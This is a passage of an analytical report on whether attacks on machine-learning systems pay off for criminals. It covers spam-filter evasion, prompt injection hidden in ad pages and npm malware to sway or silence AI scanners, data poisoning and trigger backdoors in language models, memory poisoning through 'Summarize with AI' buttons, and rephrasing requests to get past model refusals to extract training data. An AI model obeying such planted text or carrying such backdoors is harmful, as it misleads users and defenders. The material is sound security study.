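2. The access layer looks for fake accounts, stolen accounts and stolen access tokens.
3. The activity layer compares the account's behaviour with that of ordinary users, such as how fast it acts and whom it contacts.
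4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example for nudity or hate speech.

Research on evading spam filters mostly assumes that a single model checks content and returns a result immediately, so an attacker can change a post, resubmit it and learn from each result. At Facebook, many rapid attempts would trigger the automation layer before the attacker had learned much about the model that checks posts.

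A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. They may keep editing a picture when they were blocked for posting too fast or for using an account that already looked fake. The layers also affect one another, so Facebook may allow fewer actions from an account that looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block. It may also respond to the same post differently at different times, by banning the user, removing the post, asking the user to prove they are human, or waiting.

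This makes trial and error harder. Suppose a spammer has five ideas for getting past each of four layers. If Facebook revealed which layer had blocked each attempt, the spammer could solve one layer at a time and would need at most 20 attempts. Without that information, the spammer may have to try up to 625 combinations, and will lose an account on many of those attempts.

A single spam post earns little because few people who see an advertisement for fake designer sunglasses, for example, buy a pair. A spammer therefore has to post a great deal to earn a living. This generally requires automation, which the first layer looks for, and produces behaviour unlike an ordinary user's. A spammer who posted by hand and imitated normal behaviour would be harder to catch, but would earn too little to justify the effort. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it acceptable for the activity layer to miss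 such spammers, because there will be few of them.

Their account explains the design but gives no success rates. The documents that Reuters obtained show that scammers also have other ways to reach Facebook's users. Paid advertising may suit them better than spam because advertisers normally reach thousands of strangers.

### The labour behind a successful evasion

Academic papers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries the attacker sends to the model. A 2021 contest showed how misleading this can be. *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), by CUJO AI, the security company that supplied the detector, gives the rules. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, so that seven models each put the probability of phishing below 10%. A page earned one point for each model it got past, for a maximum of 70, and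 the number of queries decided ties.

Four teams scored 70. The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries, 47% fewer than the third-place contestant, who worked alone and used 608. But the winners finished on day 42, the last day of the contest, while the third-place contestant finished on day 12.

If everybody had worked every day from the start, the winners would have spent 84 days of labour and the contestant in third place 12. At an assumed price of one cent per query and $400 per day of skilled work, the two attacks would have cost:

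| | First place | Third place |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | $3.20 | $6.08 |
| Labour | $33,600 | $4,800 |
| Total | $33,603 | $4,806 |

The winners would have saved $2.88 on queries and spent $28,800 more on labour. The true difference was probably smaller, because the winners spent part of the time waiting to see how others did, and nobody recorded working hours. They had considered an automated attack that would have used many more queries, but dropped it when they saw how few the leader had needed. A criminal would have had no reason to drop it unless the queries were expensive or likely to attract attention.

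The team in fourth place used 9,982 queries, and Apruzzese and colleagues believe it automated them with little human effort. For a criminal, this might have been the cheapest of the four attacks. But making many queries doesn't guarantee success. The contestant in ninth place made 110,222 and scored three points.

The contest was also easier than real crime in that contestants saw a probability from the models after every attempt, so they could tell whether they were getting closer to evading detection. A phisher facing the commercial detector from 2022 would have had to subscribe to the product, visit the phishing page and wait to see whether the company blocked it.

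Expert knowledge mattered more than calculation in a related 2020 contest to get 50 malicious programs past malware detectors. The winning attackers hid each program inside another, a well-known technique, and got all 50 past every detector. One of those detectors had stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the contest.

Criminals can reuse a trick like this, which spreads its cost over many victims. CUJO AI expected most tricks to work either on every phishing page or on none, and the winning teams did use one method for all ten pages. But reuse also helps defenders, who can block everything that shares a recognisable feature. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos considered variety the expensive part of an attack. In an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, he bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours if anyone used them at scale. The attacker would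 then have to rewrite the tool.

Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher in the field, replied that academic attacks were still useful for finding blind spots and making attacks harder. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two were talking about different kinds of criminals. Berlin meant someone who attacks thousands of computers, while the attacker in research papers is often subtle and has a particular target.

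Mass phishers constantly need new variants of their scams, which they can make with simple edits such as cropping and blurring. An attacker who can steal millions by fooling one model, as in the fraud against a tax authority's facial recognition system, may need to succeed only briefly and can justify weeks of preparation.

### Hidden messages to AI reviewers

Some companies now use language models to review advertisements and check software for malicious code. Criminals have begun to write messages to these models to evade detection, which is a form of indirect prompt injection.

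In March 2026, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* described a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page posed as new instructions for an AI reviewer and told it to approve the advertisement. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had first reported the page in December 2025 and believes it was the first known case of its kind. The page is good evidence that a scammer tried this method, but although Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass", it knows of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in actual use.

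The security company Koi found a similar case on npm, a public registry from which programmers download ready-made code. A malicious package there imitated a popular tool and, once installed, collected passwords and access keys from the computer's settings and sent them to the attacker. Its code also contained a sentence, with no function in the program, addressed to any AI reader and stating that the package was legitimate.

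Koi doesn't know whether the sentence ever fooled a scanner. The package had almost 17,000 downloads, but a simpler explanation for its survival is that npm never removed it after a security project identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024. The attacker kept publishing new versions, which the vulnerability databases did not flag. Changing the version number helped the attacker more than the message to the AI did, and the message led Koi's own scanner to the package.

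The strongest evidence that such messages can work comes from a different method. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) examines a package from a wave of malicious software known as Shai-Hulud. The package opened with text on a subject that AI companies' safety filters block. The attacker wanted to make the model refuse to read the file, rather than persuade it that the code was safe, because a badly designed scanner may treat the lack of an answer as a clean result.

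Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, gave the file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude's safety filter stopped the analysis in every set-up. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a filter blocked the answer when Cohen used the programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running on a local computer all read the file to the end and reported both the malicious code and the planted text. In some blocked cases, the model had already begun to describe the malware when the filter deleted its answer.

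The method can stop some AI scanners from giving an answer, at least with the settings Cohen tested in June 2026. That doesn't mean it got malware onto anyone's computer. For that to happen, a company would also have to treat a refusal as approval and have no other check that caught the package. Cohen found several warning signs that can be detected without AI, including a program that runs automatically during installation and a large block of disguised code.

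Researchers at the security company Socket reached a similar conclusion about the same kind of text in related packages, as SC Media reported. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes their judgement that the text is "not a magical bypass against static detection", which examines code without running it. The researchers considered it a practical trick against systems that rely on a language model for the first check and don't separate the suspicious file from the model's instructions.

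Criminals have reason to try these messages even if they rarely work, because adding a paragraph to a file takes almost no effort. For the hypothetical phishing crew, a message that increased revenue by 1% would bring in an extra $1,350. The main drawback is the risk of discovery. Honest developers have little reason to include a message telling an AI scanner that their package is safe, so defenders can find malware by searching for such messages.

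## Data poisoning

A phisher who evades a filter has to disguise every new page. The effect of poisoning can last longer, because a model that has learned the attacker's material can keep making the same mistake for as long as anyone uses it. Poisoning can also be cheap. In one experiment, $60 a year was enough to control tens of thousands of pictures in a data set that developers were still downloading. Still, poisoning hasn't become a criminal business. The people known to attempt it are mostly spammers, propagandists and others who already have a use for the result.

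### How planted data reaches a model

Text planted on the web goes through six steps before it can affect anyone who uses a language model:

1. The attacker publishes it, for example on their own website, in a comment section or in a Wikipedia article.
2. A crawler, which is a program that copies web pages in bulk, saves the page. Many developers get their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
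3. The developer extracts the text and filters out duplicates, spam and poor writing.
4. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in the text that remains.
5. In post-training, the developer trains the model on a smaller, usually private collection of examples, so that it answers questions, refuses dangerous requests or operates tools. This can weaken what the model learned from the planted text.
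6. The developer releases the model, and people begin to use it.

Planted text creates a backdoor only if it links a trigger to a behaviour. Suppose an attacker publishes hundreds of pages in which the phrase "violet anchor nine" always comes just before praise for the same fraudulent broker. The phrase appears nowhere else, so the model has only these pages to learn from, and it may start praising the broker whenever the phrase appears in its input. The developer's tests probably don't contain the phrase, so the model passes them. But customers won't type the phrase either, so the attacker has to get it into the model's input some other way, perhaps in an email that the model reads on somebody's behalf.

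### What $60 buys

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an outsider would alter the data.

Large image data sets are often lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and raise copyright problems. Users download the pictures from the original websites. Some of those websites' owners have since let their domain names expire, and whoever buys such a name can put a different picture at the old address. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten data sets and found that less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million pictures, that is roughly 40,000 pictures.

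The researchers then bought six domains that appeared in each data set and recorded who requested the images. A strict test that excluded ordinary crawlers showed that people downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month. Across all the data sets, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned, but they served error messages instead.

To test whether poisoning would work, researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The pictures they replaced had captions useful for the attack and were on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. The attack made the model mislabel a target picture 60% of the time. In a separate test, it made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a target picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

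Wikipedia was also vulnerable, because many developers train on snapshots that it publishes twice a month. The program that makes the snapshots works through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict to within about half an hour when it will copy a given page. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before the program copies the page stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, assuming no bans or limits on how fast one person can edit.

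They also checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain method. In one older data set, they found a single domain that had both a new owner and new pictures. The owner was a speculator whose server answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. They found no sign of the attack in LAION-400M.

Six of the data sets now come with a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that downloaders can discard any that have changed. Discarding them stops the attack but also removes a lot of good data. In the older data set, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million pictures still online matched the originals exactly.

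### A backdoor from 250 documents

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison an attacker needed as a percentage of the training data. This suggested that large models were safer, because even 0.1% of a huge data set is an enormous amount of text to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

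In one experiment, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, which was more than 20 times the size of the smallest model's.

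Making a model output gibberish is of little use to a thief. An extortionist could threaten to publish the trigger, but the developer could block the phrase. The experiment also put the documents directly into the training data and stopped before post-training, so it did not test whether an outsider could get them there or whether the backdoor would survive post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

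Souly and colleagues also taught an existing model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and found that further training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour. In another test, they poisoned the examples used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it complied when the trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An attack on refusals would worry a developer more than a change of language, but outsiders can seldom access the examples used to teach them. A criminal would probably have to infiltrate a contractor that writes them.

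### Getting into the data and surviving training

Two studies from 2026 address the questions that the 250-document experiment left open. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in training data. They copied pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments in the copies with planted ones, and ran the altered pages through the filters of an openly documented data set.

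| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who chose pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to plant 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible with automated commenting. Most of the failures would be on pages with no comment section, and an attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 comments, provided that the websites accepted them all and a crawler later visited every page. Companies with private crawlers and stricter filters may let far fewer comments through.

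The researchers also trained models on text that favoured one company over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When the planted text made up 0.1% of the data, their largest model favoured the chosen company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After post-training, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than three. Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish triggers but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

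Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got a much stronger result with a backdoor that a criminal could use. They planted documents stating, as if it were routine technical advice, that a certain trigger calls for a certain command. The command downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. After pretraining, they used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer.

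The researchers tested two triggers. One was a strange string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file location containing the word "anthropic", which might come up naturally on a computer at that company. They gave each agent about 1,000 requests, 32 times each, and counted a request as a success if the agent issued the command at least once.

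| Model size (parameters) | File location | Strange string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. Larger models were more vulnerable, whereas Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed more of the poison from larger models. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary text also discusses Citroën and Renault, while nothing else in the data contradicts a made-up rule about file locations. Documents that stated the rule worked far better than sample conversations in which an agent followed it. With the file-location trigger, the sample conversations had a success rate of only 3.2% in the largest model.

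These figures required planted text to make up 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 short documents. Graf and colleagues' estimates imply that an attacker would have to comment on nearly 13 million suitable pages to plant that many. With 2,500 documents, the strange string worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. Hu and colleagues didn't test the file-location trigger with so few documents, and it might work more often.

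### Why poisoning is hard to turn into money

A criminal crew that plants this backdoor has no way of knowing which developers will use its pages, or when. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 with training data that ended in December 2023, so anything planted in that data took at least seven months to reach users. The crew could go on phishing in the meantime, so the greater problem is the lack of feedback. A phisher can fix a failed page the same afternoon, but a poisoner discovers a mistake only when the model comes out, and then has to start again with the next one. The crew could rehearse by training its own model, but it would need expensive computers and would have to guess how the real developer trains.

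DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) shows how much data poisoning depends on luck. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched the web archive Common Crawl for state propaganda, then gave a Llama 3.1 model the opening sentences of articles to see whether it could complete them. The model reproduced almost word for word one article from the Russian broadcaster RT that the archive had saved at least 17 times. Another Russian operation had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Many pages from a Chinese network were saved empty because their text loads through scripts, which the crawler doesn't run.

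These uncertainties multiply. Suppose the plan works only if a crawler saves the pages, the filters keep them, the backdoor survives post-training, and the model becomes popular with people worth robbing. If each has an even chance, the plan succeeds one time in 16. The hypothetical crew that poisoned a fraud filter had a 50% chance of success and an expected take of $100,000. With a one-in-16 chance, its expected take would be $12,500, about a fifth of what it spent on preparation.

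Criminals might still take such a gamble if it cost only $60 and an afternoon's work, but the cheap attacks in these experiments produced little they could sell. The backdoor that reliably ran a thief's program needed half a million documents.

That backdoor only gets the crew into a computer. The crew still has to steal something or demand a ransom, and it could have bought access to a company's network immediately for an average of $439. The backdoor would be worth far more if it reached thousands of companies through one popular agent. But the command always contains the same web address, so security companies could block that address for everyone else after the first victim reported it.

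Poisoning one company's own model would avoid some of this uncertainty, but few companies leave their training data open to outsiders.

### Poisoners who already have a use for the result

Spammers who mislead an email filter avoid nearly all of these problems. They know which filter they want to change, the filter learns from users' reports, and they can check the result by emailing their own account. They already have something to sell, so each extra message that gets through is worth money. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers had recently made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. These attempts were criminal poisoning for profit, but like evasion, they protected an existing business.

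Another method makes a spam filter too strict. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes research in which the attacker sends ordinary-looking emails from a blacklisted address. The filter labels them as spam and learns from them, so it may begin to block genuine mail, and an annoyed user might then switch it off.

Artists use poisoning to protect their work. Researchers at the University of Chicago released two free tools, Glaze and Nightshade, that change a picture in ways people barely notice. A model trained on pictures treated with Glaze learns the wrong artistic style. Enough pictures treated with Nightshade can teach a model to draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. An artist doesn't need to know which model will be affected or sell anything afterwards, because the poisoning succeeds if developers decide that paying for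 pictures is safer than taking them.

Propagandists don't need to turn an attack into money either, because a government pays them for influence. Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Hardly anyone reads them; The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network was apparently aimed at chatbots.

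Nobody has established how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found a much lower rate a month later. Its researchers collected 416 answers to 13 questions from four chatbots, and found that 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came in response to questions on obscure topics that few reliable sources had covered. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for using questions designed to get around safety filters and for counting some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation. Their sample was small, and the chatbots in both tests are now old.

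Neither test shows that the propaganda had entered the models' training data, because chatbots also search the web. NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza (2025), described the network's target as the chatbots' "retrieved data". However, some Pravda material is now available for training. DFRLab found 37 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Most were too recent for Llama 3.1 to have learned from, so the researchers couldn't test their effect. Developers can remove such material once they know where it comes from, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the whole network.

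### Changing what a chatbot looks up or remembers

People often use "poisoning" to mean planting material that a chatbot finds in a web search or stores in its memory. This leaves the model itself unchanged, and it pays criminals much sooner than poisoning the training data would.

| | Training data | Web search | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest effect | When a new model comes out | When the chatbot finds the page | In the next conversation |
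| How the attacker can test it | Usually after release | By asking the chatbot | By trying it on their own account |
| Who it can affect | Anyone who uses the model | People who ask a related question | The user whose memory has changed |
| How to undo it | Retrain the model | Block the website | Delete the memory |

Scammers have used the search method for an old fraud. They publish fake customer service numbers, and when someone asks an AI search tool how to reach a company, it may give the scammer's number. Gizmodo notes that con artists did the same with ordinary Google searches for years. People have lost money after calling numbers that appeared in Google's AI summaries, according to the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025). TechNadu's *Google AI Scam* names one of them, property executive Alex Rivlin, who thought he was talking to the cruise company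 Royal Caribbean. The scammers already knew how to get money from callers and needed the AI tool only to get people to call.

A more elaborate scheme targeted programmers and their AI assistants. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a criminal who created a fake version of the software interface for Solana, a cryptocurrency network. Any program that used it sent payments to the criminal's wallet. The criminal promoted the interface through tutorials, forum posts and dozens of code repositories, so that AI coding assistants might recommend it. The stolen money arrives directly in cryptocurrency, which solves the cash-out problem.

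Search Engine Journal reported that at least five people put the fake interface in their public code, and that some of them seem to have used AI tools. This doesn't prove that an assistant recommended it, because they could have found it in a tutorial. SC Media said the scheme targeted the assistants' training data or search functions, so it may not have involved training.

Marketers have begun to use the third method, poisoning an assistant's memory. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to plant recommendations. Typically, a website offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant obeys, it may favour that company in later conversations.

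The companies worked in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. A website owner can add such a button with a free, ready-made tool, so even a small increase in sales would cover the cost. Microsoft doesn't report whether anyone's sales rose. It found that the method's success varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier attempts no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

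All the companies were real businesses, and none appeared to be scammers. A fake investment site could use the same button, but a recommendation that pays off over months is worth less to a criminal whose site may be gone within days.

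## Recovering private data from a model

Attackers can also try to recover the data a model was trained on. A hospital's model may have learned from patient records and a bank's from account histories, and thieves already break into databases for such data. Researchers have developed three main ways of getting it from a model, and used one of them to recover text from ChatGPT for about two cents a passage. But most of what these methods recover is material the attacker already has, could find for free or can't choose.

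### Working backwards from a model's answers

*Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) traces model inversion to research on pharmacogenetics, the study of how genes affect a patient's response to drugs. Suppose a model recommends a dose of blood thinner based on a patient's age, weight and one genetic marker. An attacker who knows the patient's age, weight and actual dose can try each possible marker and see which one makes the model recommend that dose. This can work even on patients whose records were never in the training data, because the model has learned how the marker affects people in general.

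A second kind of inversion reconstructs a typical member of a category. If a face-recognition model has a category for each employee of a company, an attacker can start with a random image and keep changing it to make the model more confident that it shows a particular employee. An attacker can also train another model to reconstruct inputs from the first model's answers, which may recover particular training examples.

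None of this recovered data, including genetic markers, has an obvious criminal buyer. Most people's photographs are easy to find online, and they are sharper than a reconstructed likeness.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference relies on the fact that a language model is usually a little less surprised by text it has seen before. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The standard measure of surprise is the loss:

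loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A token with a 90% probability has a loss of about 0.11, and one with a 10% probability has a loss of about 2.3. A low average loss suggests that the text was in the training data, but common phrases also have a low loss. In the strongest attacks, the attacker therefore trains many reference models on similar data, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

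Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to test this attack. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Against models trained in the usual way, which saw each text once, the attack never reached 0.7. It scored only 0.553 against the largest model, which had about a billion parameters. The attack worked better when a model saw text more than once. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

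Few criminals could afford thousands of reference models, and cheaper attacks do no better. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 attacks on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the two best each had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these, which was also among the simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

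Some earlier studies reported much better results because their tests were flawed. One popular test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as examples of training data and articles from after 2023 as examples of text the model was not trained on. According to *CheckMIABench* (2026), a method that never used the model could identify 94.7% of the training articles while wrongly flagging only 5% of the others, far better than any attack proposed for the test. The method could evidently distinguish older articles from newer ones by their text alone.

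Fine-tuned models, which a company has trained further on its own smaller data set, are more vulnerable. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned model's loss with the original model's over short stretches of text. Their attack had an average AUC of 0.839 across eleven data sets. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of records outside the training data, it identified 14.6% of the training records.

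Even this would leave a criminal with mostly false matches if few of the records tested were in the training data. Suppose the criminal tests 10,000 records, of which 100 were used in training. The attack would correctly flag about 15 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. The attack also needs the loss for every token. An attacker can calculate this for a downloaded model, and some server software provides it, but commercial chatbots usually don't.

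The attacker must also already have at least part of the record. If the model was trained on cancer patients, as in an example from Zhang and colleagues, a match would reveal the diagnosis only to an attacker whose part of the record didn't include it. The test also doesn't reliably identify text worth extracting, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between vulnerability to the test and vulnerability to extraction.

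### Two cents a passage from ChatGPT

In training-data extraction, the attacker doesn't need to have the record already. The best-known example is *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It repeated the word a few hundred times and then produced other text, mostly nonsense but some copied word for word from its training data.

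The researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages with $200 of queries, or two cents each. The passages included parts of novels, fragments of computer code, a website's terms of service and lists of academic references. Few of these would interest a thief, but the researchers also checked 15,000 outputs and found real personal information in about 17%. They describe it as belonging to dozens of people. If that means 50, the queries cost $4 per person.

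The attacker could not choose whose details appeared, so those people were not necessarily worth robbing. Some words worked much better than others ("company" produced over 100 times as much training data as "know"), but no word would reliably produce a particular person's details. A thief looking for bank customers would have to keep collecting random text and hope that it included some.

The researchers also had to work out which outputs were real. They compared them with nine terabytes of public web text, which took a large computer three weeks for all the models in the study. The $200 does not include this cost. Every passage they confirmed this way was already public, whereas a criminal would want private passages, which nobody can check against the web. About one in seven of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details contained no real ones.

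Nasr and colleagues reported the flaw to OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI helped mitigate it, though the paper doesn't describe what the company changed. The trick did not work on any other commercial model the researchers tried, so a criminal business built on it would have depended on one provider not noticing.

### Books as evidence in court

Later research shows people can extract much longer texts if they already know what to ask for. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 at first refused, so the researchers varied the spelling, capitals and word order of the instruction until one version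 worked. They then asked each model to continue, often hundreds of times.

The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered nearly word for word and what the requests to continue cost. Each result comes from one run, with different settings for each model, so the figures don't show which model is most vulnerable in general.

| Model | Share of the book | Cost |
|---|---|---|
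| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Most of the researchers' other attempts recovered no more than a tenth of the book. All four models are now old, but the method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies.

Pirates have little reason to copy books this way, because the most complete copy cost more than a new book and still contained errors. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book."

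But extraction could be worth a lot to the book's publisher. In the United States, AI companies argue that training on copyrighted books is fair use, an exception to copyright that favours uses which add something new. Courts largely accepted this in two 2025 cases, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta. Both judges noted that the authors had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. In Germany, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI, and the court found that both the song lyrics a model produced and the copy memorised inside it could infringe copyright. OpenAI has appealed.

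A publisher who spends $120 on extraction might therefore gain evidence for a claim worth far more. The problems that make the method useless to a thief don't apply, because the publisher knows which text it wants, has the original to compare with the output, and can seek damages without finding a buyer. The court may still ask how hard the publisher had to work to get the text, so the results from Gemini and Grok are especially useful, because both models started copying without being tricked.

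Researchers gain too, because they can publish a successful extraction and it helps developers find leaks. This may explain why they have published so much on a method that so few criminals are known to use.

### What a stranger can learn about a patient

Medical records are a better target than the public web because they are private and the victims may pay to keep them private. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 real patients, with names included. Each patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, such as depression or HIV. They then asked the model to write a note about a particular patient, giving it different amounts of information, and checked whether the note revealed the patient's diagnoses.

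They did the same for similar patients whose notes had not been in the training data. The last column shows how much better the model did for patients whose notes it had been trained on, which separates memorised facts from guesses based on details such as age.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUC | Gain from training on the patient's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job and number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
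| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, birth date, date of last visit, doctor and location of practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

A stranger with only public facts learned almost nothing about a patient, but someone with the details from an appointment reminder learned a lot, particularly about abortion (AUC 0.91) and HIV (0.82). Given these details, the model copied passages from the patient's real notes into nearly 96% of the notes it generated, often from several visits.

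These figures overstate what a blackmailer would get. About 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. The scores also count only the notes that mentioned the diagnosis, and for HIV only about a third did across all the tests. The researchers also tested the model before any post-training. Post-training might suppress the copying, but it might also make the model more likely to answer a direct question about a patient.

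Other experiments have also found that attackers who know little about a person can recover little of that person's private data. For *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned a model on medical conversations with invented personal details added. Given only a name, their attack included the right email address among its 50 best guesses for about 16% of people, and the right birth date for 0.2%. Some of the email addresses were probably easy to guess from the name. Knowing more about the person, such as their symptoms, could make the attack considerably more successful.

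In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), a model fine-tuned on patient records reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information in 10,000 answers. However, as Ronaghi and colleagues point out, this line of research assumes that the attacker already has the beginning of the patient's note. Anyone who has stolen that much has probably stolen the rest. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) makes a more plausible assumption, that the attacker has part of the training data in anonymised form and wants the missing names, but still describes this as a worst case.

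### Why a thief would rather have the database

Access to a company's network sells for an average of $439. If the company has records on 10,000 customers, that is 4.4 cents per customer, compared with perhaps $4 for each person whose details turned up in ChatGPT's output. The true cost is higher because the intruder still has to find the database and copy it without getting caught, but the intruder can also use the same access to demand a ransom. Someone who buys records that have already leaked avoids the break-in, and the seller can spread the cost of the theft over many buyers.

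| | Extracting from a model | Buying leaked records | Breaking into a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Fragments, some of them invented | Whatever the thief copied | Whole records |
| Freshness | No newer than the training data | No newer than the theft | Current |
| Choosing a victim | Rarely possible without inside knowledge | By searching the file | By searching the database |

Freshness matters because people change their phone numbers and banks replace stolen cards. A thief can also test a sample of a stolen database before using or selling the rest. A card number extracted from a model might be valid, expired or made up, and the attacker would have to try it to find out.

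### When extraction might pay

A criminal might do better attacking a model than a database if a company fine-tuned the model on valuable records, let outsiders query it and guarded the original database well. This is possible, since the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues let outsiders query their models far more often than they gave them access to their training data. The survey doesn't show how many of the open models were trained on private records.

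The attacker would also need a way to pick victims. A crew that had bought stolen mailboxes could search them for appointment reminders, which contain the same details that worked in Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment. The crew could then ask the clinic's model about each patient and try to blackmail those with embarrassing diagnoses.

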